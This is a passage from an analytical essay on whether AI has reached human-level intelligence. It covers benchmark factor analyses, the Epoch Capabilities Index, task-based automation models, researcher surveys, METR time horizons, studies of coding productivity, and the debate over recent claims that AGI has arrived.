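More recent studies mostly find a large general factor, but its size depends on the models, the tests and the method. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that it accounted for almost 70%, and that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

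In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a weaker pattern, with the first component accounting for only about half the variance. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and it combined high scores at operating computers with low scores at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

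Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists spent decades assembling a wide enough range of tests for people, and that machines may need a different range. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, some of the general factor in models comes from overlap among the benchmarks.

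Krakauer examined whether the factor is changing over time. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then grouped models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the following six months, and 64% after that, when developers began training models to reason at length. He suggests that models have started to specialise.

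The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts are too few to confirm the change. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give a fairly large first component. When he added models one at a time instead of splitting them up, the first component stayed above 90%.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But much of this result follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so after it is removed, what is left of each model's five scores must add up to almost zero. A model that is above average on some benchmarks must then be below average on others, and the correlations must average about −1/4. His average was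 −0.24. Two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated, competition mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with short programming problems. This is more informative, because it suggests that the models do differ in more than one way.

### An index that assumes a single scale

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking the tests through models that have taken several of them, and it gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version built from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its core is one equation:

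$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

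Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where $\alpha_b$ is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where $\alpha_b$ is 0.21.

The equation gives each model only one capability value, so it assumes a single scale in advance. Suppose two benchmarks, one of coding and one of understanding images, have the same difficulty and steepness. One model scores 80% on coding and 20% on images, and another does the reverse. The best-fitting capability is the same for both models, so the index would rate two very different systems as equal. That capability predicts a score of 50% on each benchmark, which is off by 30 points every time, and only these errors would show that the models differ.

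Ho and colleagues say that a single number "of course" can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their index accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores, which is good for one number. But they found that Claude models did better than predicted at software engineering and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on that benchmark.

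The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking just as the choice of weights does, because including a benchmark gives it a weight. If someone split the coding benchmark into two similar halves, coding would count double, and the model that is better at coding would move ahead without having changed. Ho and colleagues warn about this kind of arbitrary split.

Epoch also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported that most generations of Claude had an advantage in software, but that two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, came within a point of their general score in mathematics. A model's unevenness can therefore shrink when its developers work on a weakness. The mathematics and software versions can't show whether AI is improving faster in one field than the other,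 because Epoch scales all the versions to rise at the same overall pace (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

Even where the order of models is clear, the size of the gaps between their scores depends on the equation used to calculate them. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any given benchmark, each rise multiplies the ratio of expected right answers to wrong ones by the same factor. This gives "equal" a precise meaning, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this meaning comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, and that equal steps in score needn't match equal steps in real ability. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the index relies on those assumptions.

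### Why the scores rise together

Scores in different subjects can be closely correlated simply because AI is improving. For example, one model from 2023 might score 30 in mathematics and 40 in writing, while another scores 40 and 30. In 2025, one model might score 80 in mathematics and 90 in writing, while another scores 90 and 80. The correlation is −1 within each year, because the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, but it is 0.92 across all four models.

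The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these figures. One of its sets of results covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank such different models in the same order.

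Krakauer tried to correct for release dates by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but probably not most of it. His correction doesn't remove other common causes. Companies release large and small models at the same time, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability. Most models also learn from much the same text by similar methods, and their developers try to do well on the same famous benchmarks.

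Why scores rise together hardly matters to a buyer, because a general score will help them choose a model if larger and newer models are better at most things. It matters to anyone who wants to know what future models will be able to do. Epoch's article on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything.

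The benchmark correlations would look much the same whether the link between abilities is deep or contingent. Claudiness is weak evidence that it is contingent, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Other evidence suggests a deep link. Larger models in the families Ruan and colleagues studied improved across the board without a different recipe for each skill, and reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve results in other fields. The truth is probably a mixture. The question matters for Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion, which depends on the abilities people care about rising along with skill at designing AI. Past correlations support that premise much better if the link is deep, because if it is contingent, someone would have to keep paying for each improvement.

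### Why people don't fit on the models' scale

When two models are far apart on a general index, the higher one is very likely to be better at most of what benchmarks test. When they are close, the buyer should look at scores for the particular job. None of this tells us where to put people, because a correlation takes no account of how high the scores are. An extreme example makes the problem clear:

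| | Law exam | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 15 |
| Person | 60 | 95 |

The models' scores have a correlation of 1, so one number per model describes them perfectly. That scale doesn't fit the person, who scores between Models 1 and 2 on the law exam. A model on this trend would need 410 marks out of 100 in law to match the person at spatial puzzles.

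A general factor in people doesn't remove the problem, because the factors in people and in models each describe only differences within their own group. Psychologists can compare two groups on one scale only if members with the same ability have the same expected score on each test, whichever group they belong to. The person and the models in the table are far from meeting this condition. The Epoch index isn't designed to meet it, since the difficulty of its benchmarks reflects what is hard for AI systems, not for people.

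*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes nine human groups alongside AI models, from average people to committees of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index cannot rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. To build a version with one scale, the lab therefore had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

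The lab then described each model and each group of people by four abilities instead of one, and this version was much better at predicting scores that had not been used to fit it. The best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the relevant field 81.2%, and skilled people from outside it 22%. The lab thinks this lead reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably ahead of average people but behind experts.

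The exact positions are uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to add assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Without these assumptions, the four abilities came out differently from run to run. Even with them, four of the ten runs put the best models below the average person on puzzles. The lab also wrote days before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, so the human lead on puzzles may be smaller now. The reversal is more certain, because it appears in the raw scores without any statistical model.

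Other measurements compare a system with people one ability at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten scores, which form a jagged profile ranging from zero to full marks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes to report, for each of ten mental faculties, the percentage of people a system outperforms. It illustrates this with hypothetical systems and warns that a real system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. Testers would need to repeat tasks many times to tell a jagged profile from random variation.

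Even ten separate scores may be too coarse. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. The consultants could not have worked out which tasks to leave to the AI from a high average score, or from a high score for "reasoning".

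## Whether automating tasks amounts to replacing a worker

Whether automating all of a worker's tasks amounts to replacing the worker depends on what the job involves besides those separate tasks. If AI learned to do every one of a management consultant's tasks well, it might seem to have become a consultant. If it had, the automation view and the yardstick view would lead to the same conclusion, because automating enough tasks would produce human-level AI.

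### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson's employment test combines the two views. He suggested it as a replacement for Turing's imitation game in a 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test measures progress towards human-level AI as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

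Applying this test doesn't require a definition of intelligence, and employers already have ways to judge whether work is acceptable. But Nilsson counted jobs rather than tasks, and the two counts can differ widely. In an economy with ten jobs, each made up of ten equally long tasks, machines that do nine tasks in every job would automate 90% of the work but score 0% on Nilsson's test, because they can't do any job completely. They would score lower than machines that do all of one job and none of the others, which would automate 10% of the work and score 10%.

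Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, rising to 60% in ten years. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. The respondents therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take about as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%, and it is during that last step that machines replace workers in the imaginary economy.

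Nilsson argued for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job. His slides for a 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quote Turing's remark that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. That remark is about hardware, though, and somebody still has to supply a program for each kind of work. Nilsson hoped that teaching could replace most of that programming.

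### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists often analyse automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, an approach that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularised in 2003. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, whose rules a programmer can write out, and make people more productive at others, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading customers. They had earlier studied a large bank that started processing cheques from digital images. In one department, software took over much of the clerks' work. In another, which dealt with exceptions such as overdrafts and stopped payments, managers combined different clerks' tasks into broader jobs.

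The bank could reorganise because the tasks in a job can be divided between software and people. Suppose ten clerks each spend 90% of their time on tasks that software can now do. The remaining work adds up to one full-time job, so the bank can give it all to one clerk and dismiss the other nine. Nine people lose their jobs even though the software can't do a clerk's whole job and would still score 0 on Nilsson's test. A company therefore doesn't need human-level AI to replace most of its workers.

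Counting tasks can also mislead, because a task that AI speeds up is not necessarily one it can automate. O\*NET, a database of American occupations, lists 18,786 tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used GPT-4 to identify those on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-4 chose 62.6% of them. If every task took equally long and the chosen ones were each done in exactly 10% less time, total working time would fall by about 6%.

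The list of tasks also changes. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this into a model in which production requires a range of tasks numbered from $N-1$ to $N$, with the ones that suit people best at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a threshold $I$, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where every task receives an equal share of spending, workers' share of income is

$$s_L=N-I$$

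If $N=10$ and $I=9.4$, workers receive 60%. When machines take over another tenth of the tasks, $I$ rises to 9.5 and the workers' share falls to 50%. If new tasks at the top then replace obsolete ones at the bottom, raising $N$ to 10.1, the share returns to 60%. In this model, machines could eventually do every task on today's list and leave people with the same share of the work as before.

Some new tasks, such as checking a machine's work, exist only because machines have taken over others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, on average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise what it had produced. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The messages don't include any checking the scientists did elsewhere,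 so the true amount may be larger. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks, at least at first. People did have this advantage over earlier machines; a power loom, for example, couldn't learn to repair looms. But a system that learned as readily as a person could take on a new task as soon as it appeared, so the rise in $N$ wouldn't help workers. An employer who hires a person also gets someone who can learn next year's tasks, which is a good reason to consider a machine's general ability as well as the number of tasks it can do.

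### Why the parts can succeed and the whole fail

Even with a fixed list, a machine that does every task well can do the job badly. Suppose a job takes ten steps, the machine does each correctly 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60$$

If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, a system that is 95% reliable at each step fails at the job about 40% of the time. To complete the job 95% of the time, it would have to be about 99.5% reliable at each step, which means making about a tenth as many errors.

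Errors needn't be independent. If they all occurred in the same unusual cases, such as claims written in a language the system reads poorly, 95% of jobs would succeed. If no job contained more than one error, only 50% would succeed. The 60% figure lies between these extremes, and an employer would need data from whole jobs to know where a real system falls.

Correcting errors matters even more. If the system or a colleague fixes four out of five errors, the error rate at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing the job correctly rises to about 90%. People also make plenty of mistakes at single steps, and they get through long jobs partly by noticing mistakes and going back. Recovering from errors may not appear on any list of tasks, but it can improve the final result more than getting modestly better at every task on the list.

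### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI researchers give very different forecasts for tasks and for jobs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

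The forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and the same chance of machines that can do every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The results are therefore not the median of respondents' answers, though people often describe them as medians.

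No individual researcher gave both answers. Grace and colleagues split the participants at random, so that 1,714 answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Random assignment means that the two groups should have held much the same opinions, so differences between the questions, rather than between the people, are the likely cause of the gap. The pattern has also appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported it from the 2016 survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026:

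| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest figures come from 1,580 people, only 10% of those contacted. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

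The estimates put the second milestone later than the first, which is odd. If doing an occupation is itself a large task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second milestone can't come later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say that they don't know what explains it. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations began by considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

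In a 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues added that some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake when it describes the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar machines from at least one job. That would explain the later date, but again only if respondents ignored the wording.

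So the gap is poor evidence that a job really is more than its tasks, and better evidence that forecasts of human-level AI are fragile. Even among people asked about tasks in 2023, those who estimated a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who estimated a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, combines the answers about tasks and occupations, summarises them by the median, and gets 2073. It also finds that the earlier date, 2047 for tasks, has received far more publicity. Readers who see only that date would not guess that a question with nearly the same meaning produced a date almost seventy years later.

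### From single documents to whole projects

Tests of AI on real work can be more informative than forecasts, but their results depend on how much of the work they include. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses single deliverables such as a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Other professionals compared a model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

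In the paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its GPT-5.2. These are remarkable results for work that skilled people are paid to do, but somebody has done part of that work before the test begins. The model receives clear instructions and the relevant files, and produces its answer in one go. In an office, the worker often has to find out what a client wants and which files matter. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context.

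*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. More than half had taken the freelancer over ten hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Several generations of models have followed, so this figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The projects also don't amount to whole jobs, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team.

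The two results from 2025 can both be true. If a project had five independent parts and a system did each one acceptably 48% of the time, it would finish about 2.5% of projects. The close match with the actual results is a coincidence, since the two tests use different fields and different standards, and many of the freelance projects needed visual work, which the models of 2025 did poorly. But the arithmetic shows how a system can be nearly as good as experts at single documents and still almost useless to somebody who wants the whole project done.

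METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how their chance of completing a task changes with the task's length. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured by how long a person takes rather than how long the AI runs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the doubling time of these horizons at about seven months since 2019, and METR's table of January 2026 puts it at 89 days since 2024. METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

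Sixteen hours sounds like two days' work, but a 50% success rate would get most employees fired. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. With a horizon of $h$ hours, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is

$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

When $h=16$, the system completes a 40-hour project about 18% of the time, and it achieves 95% success only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes. Real systems may not fail at a constant rate, and one that corrects its own errors would do better on long tasks. If the failure rate is constant, though, each doubling of the horizon also doubles the length of task that a system can do with 95% success. At recent rates, that length could grow from 70 minutes to a week's work in a few years.

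METR's tasks come mainly from software and research engineering, where a program can often check the result. Its figures are therefore better evidence about programmers than about nurses or sales managers. They also don't measure work that nobody can divide into tasks with a clear end, such as keeping a customer happy for ten years.

### Code written and software released

Programming is the best field for studying how automation affects finished products, because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves public records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who started using AI tools with similar ones and compared how the two groups' activity changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes,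 by 40%. The cumulative gain rose to 140% with interactive coding agents and to 180% with agents that work on their own.

Most of the gain disappeared in later stages of development. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with a 50% increase in projects and a 30% increase in releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use. They attribute this to weak links, stages that still depend on people and hold back everything after them. To measure the strength of this effect, they estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that production needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and an infinite elasticity would mean that either could fully replace the other.

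To see how much that limits output, suppose that AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ matter equally. (The equal weights are only for illustration.) An elasticity of 0.25 then gives output of

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $A$ and the human part both start at 1, output is 1. Raising $A$ by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only about 24%. Even raising $A$ without limit would raise output by only about 26%, because the human part limits output. If AI could fully replace human effort, the same 180% increase in $A$ would raise output by 90%.

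Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased moderately, but total app use did not. That result is harder to interpret as a limit of AI, because users have limited time, and many excellent new apps written entirely by people might not have increased total use either.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found an even larger difference between AI's share of the work and its effect on output. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (small units of a program) in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly code output by 3.6%. People would presumably have written many of those functions themselves without AI. The 3.6% is much lower than Demirer and colleagues' figures partly because it covers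 all developers, including those who rarely or never use AI.

Experiments should give cleaner answers than public records, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools, using data from February to June 2025. It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but so many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI that METR considers the new results unreliable. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the new experiment likely underestimates the benefit, and the earlier slowdown does not show how current tools affect developers' speed.

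### Results that would favour one view or the other

Supporters of both views can expect AI to do more tasks over time. They disagree about the rest of the job, which includes connecting the tasks, checking the results and learning new work. If developers have to automate each part of the rest separately, as Siegel's account of machine learning suggests, AI should get better at whole projects mainly in fields where someone has built software for that purpose. If the rest depends on general ability, as the yardstick view implies, a better general model should improve at whole projects in many fields.

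A fair test would give the same general model both single deliverables and whole projects from the same occupations, without special software for each job. If project scores caught up with deliverable scores as models improved, that would favour the yardstick view. If models did almost every deliverable well for several years but kept failing at projects, the automation view would look better, and "human-level" would be a misleading description of those models. Testers could also choose a task that first appeared after a model's training and see whether the model learned it as quickly as a new employee.

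Company data can't settle the matter as easily. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to change slowly even when the technology is good, so output could lag behind what the technology can do for years. If Demirer and colleagues' elasticity rises, the models may have become better at the remaining work, or companies may have stopped requiring a person to approve each release.

AI research may provide the earliest evidence. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, and some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI. It argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. But when Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 to name a job that would be among the last to be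 automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. The researchers may have been thinking of the part of their work that has no clear measure of success, such as deciding which problem is worth a year of effort. If a laboratory automated all its coding and experiments but still needed a few people for those decisions, it would have replaced most of its researchers without a machine that could do a researcher's whole job.

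## Whether anyone can tell when human level has been reached

A laboratory that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would probably announce that the AI had reached human level. If the term "human level" is useful, it should give outsiders a way to check that claim. Several people have made such announcements since 2023, and the arguments that followed are a test of how much the term helps in judging an actual system.

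### A claim from 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist and former director of research at Google, argued that language models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They listed five ways the models were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, do many kinds of task, work with images and sometimes sound as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They could also learn a new task from a user's instructions. For example, if a user defined "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asked for some, a model could answer "love" and "hate" without having been trained to find such pairs.

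Earlier AI did only the tasks its engineers had in mind, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider learning from instructions especially important. They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer.

ENIAC qualifies as a general-purpose computer because its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which engineers can check. Nobody has found an equally clear property that makes a mind general. The nearest equivalent in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is the claim that the models perform competently at almost any information task people can do, if someone can put it into words and measure the result. That specifies the tasks fairly well, but not what counts as competent. They admit that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and weren't qualified to practise law,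 even though they could pass the exams.

Their essay therefore argues well that AI had become general, but only weakly that it had reached the human level. Its assessment is compatible with that of Morris and colleagues, who rated the same year's ChatGPT as general but only Emerging, their lowest level for AI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes or no, which fits their evidence better than their title does. About a week later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, rejected their claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), calling such predictions breathless and untrue.

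### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already had human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* explains that they don't think an exact threshold exists. They start from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however good they are at sums. They then ask whether language models have enough breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each) to count as generally intelligent too.

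According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human range. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing asked for. In a test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they correctly identified the actual people. The middle tier requires expert work, such as winning a gold medal in an olympiad and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third requires more than we ask of other people.

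The strongest point in this argument is that people and machines should be judged by the same standard. A person who couldn't form new memories would still have general intelligence, so it would be odd to deny it to GPT-5 because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. But Chen and colleagues start from a more demanding definition, which requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Suppose there are 100 such tasks and an ordinary person can do 60 of them. A system that also does 60 is as broad as that person, but it is far from doing almost all 100. The case that AI has reached human level is therefore much stronger if a system is compared with one person than if it has to meet the definition.

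Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, though several philosophers who commented at Daily Nous thought the answers too quick. One objection is that language models have no body. They reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story finds it strange to call the objection biased towards humans, since the definition itself refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling their limbs. Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by leaving physical tasks off the list, as Morris and colleagues do.

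Another objection is that the models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when someone asks. Will Conner thinks this reply needs more argument, because on one plausible view a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues also dismiss the complaint that models need far more examples than children do. They point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The two may play equally well, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

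Models also state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment that suggests people and models are less alike than this reply implies. Both judged the reliability of news sources, and their classifications often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts, even when the question mentioned the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that behaviour is a poor guide to the process behind it. But overconfidence is a behaviour too, so a better test could measure it by asking each model how sure it is and comparing that with how often it is right.

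They mainly object that anyone who says AGI has arrived has changed the meaning of the term. They say it originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and people later redefined it as high benchmark scores or economically useful work. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, the earliest known use of the term, already described AGI partly by the industrial and military operations it could take over. Their stronger argument is that developers train models on material resembling the tests, which makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can do unfamiliar work.

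The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by typed answers alone. In principle, a big enough table listing a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. With 50 characters to choose from, there are $50^{100}$ possible messages of 100 characters, or about $10^{170}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin says the table's size doesn't matter, because the example still shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but a language model is too small to contain such a table, so its good answers to new questions need some other explanation. Maudlin thinks that how a system came about and how it works are also relevant evidence, just as a shopper who knew the market was full of wax apples would check an apple more carefully before buying it.

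*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether AI has reached human level more than to any particular answer. It treats human-level intelligence as a mix of different abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

### Feser on gold and pyrite

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser complains that Chen and colleagues never seriously try to say what intelligence is. He finds three faults in the definition they do offer. It is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, because an imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would count as gold if we defined gold as a yellowish metal. It also lists effects of intelligence, such as skill at mathematics and language, but leaves out intelligence itself. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming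 abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

Testers can easily remove the circularity by listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten abilities, without using the word "cognitive".

No list of tasks would answer the objection that computers only imitate intelligence. Feser holds that a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so it can only simulate intelligence, just as a stage magician can only simulate magic. He calls this a conceptual point, not a rival explanation of the evidence. If he is right, no future computer will be intelligent, whatever tests it passes. An employer would still need to test a system to find out whether it drafts contracts as well as a lawyer.

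His example of gold also shows that a definition needn't come first. People told gold from pyrite by properties such as weight and softness for thousands of years before anyone knew what an atom of gold was. They could because they agreed on some samples of real gold. Chen and colleagues reasonably start with human beings as the agreed samples of general intelligence, but a sample doesn't show how much a thing may differ from it and still count. Feser rightly says that they give no rule for that.

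### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X that "AGI has arrived".

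*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, compares the claims with the public evidence and notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. But The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans. Even if he did, the phrase doesn't specify which humans he meant or what the systems are smarter at.

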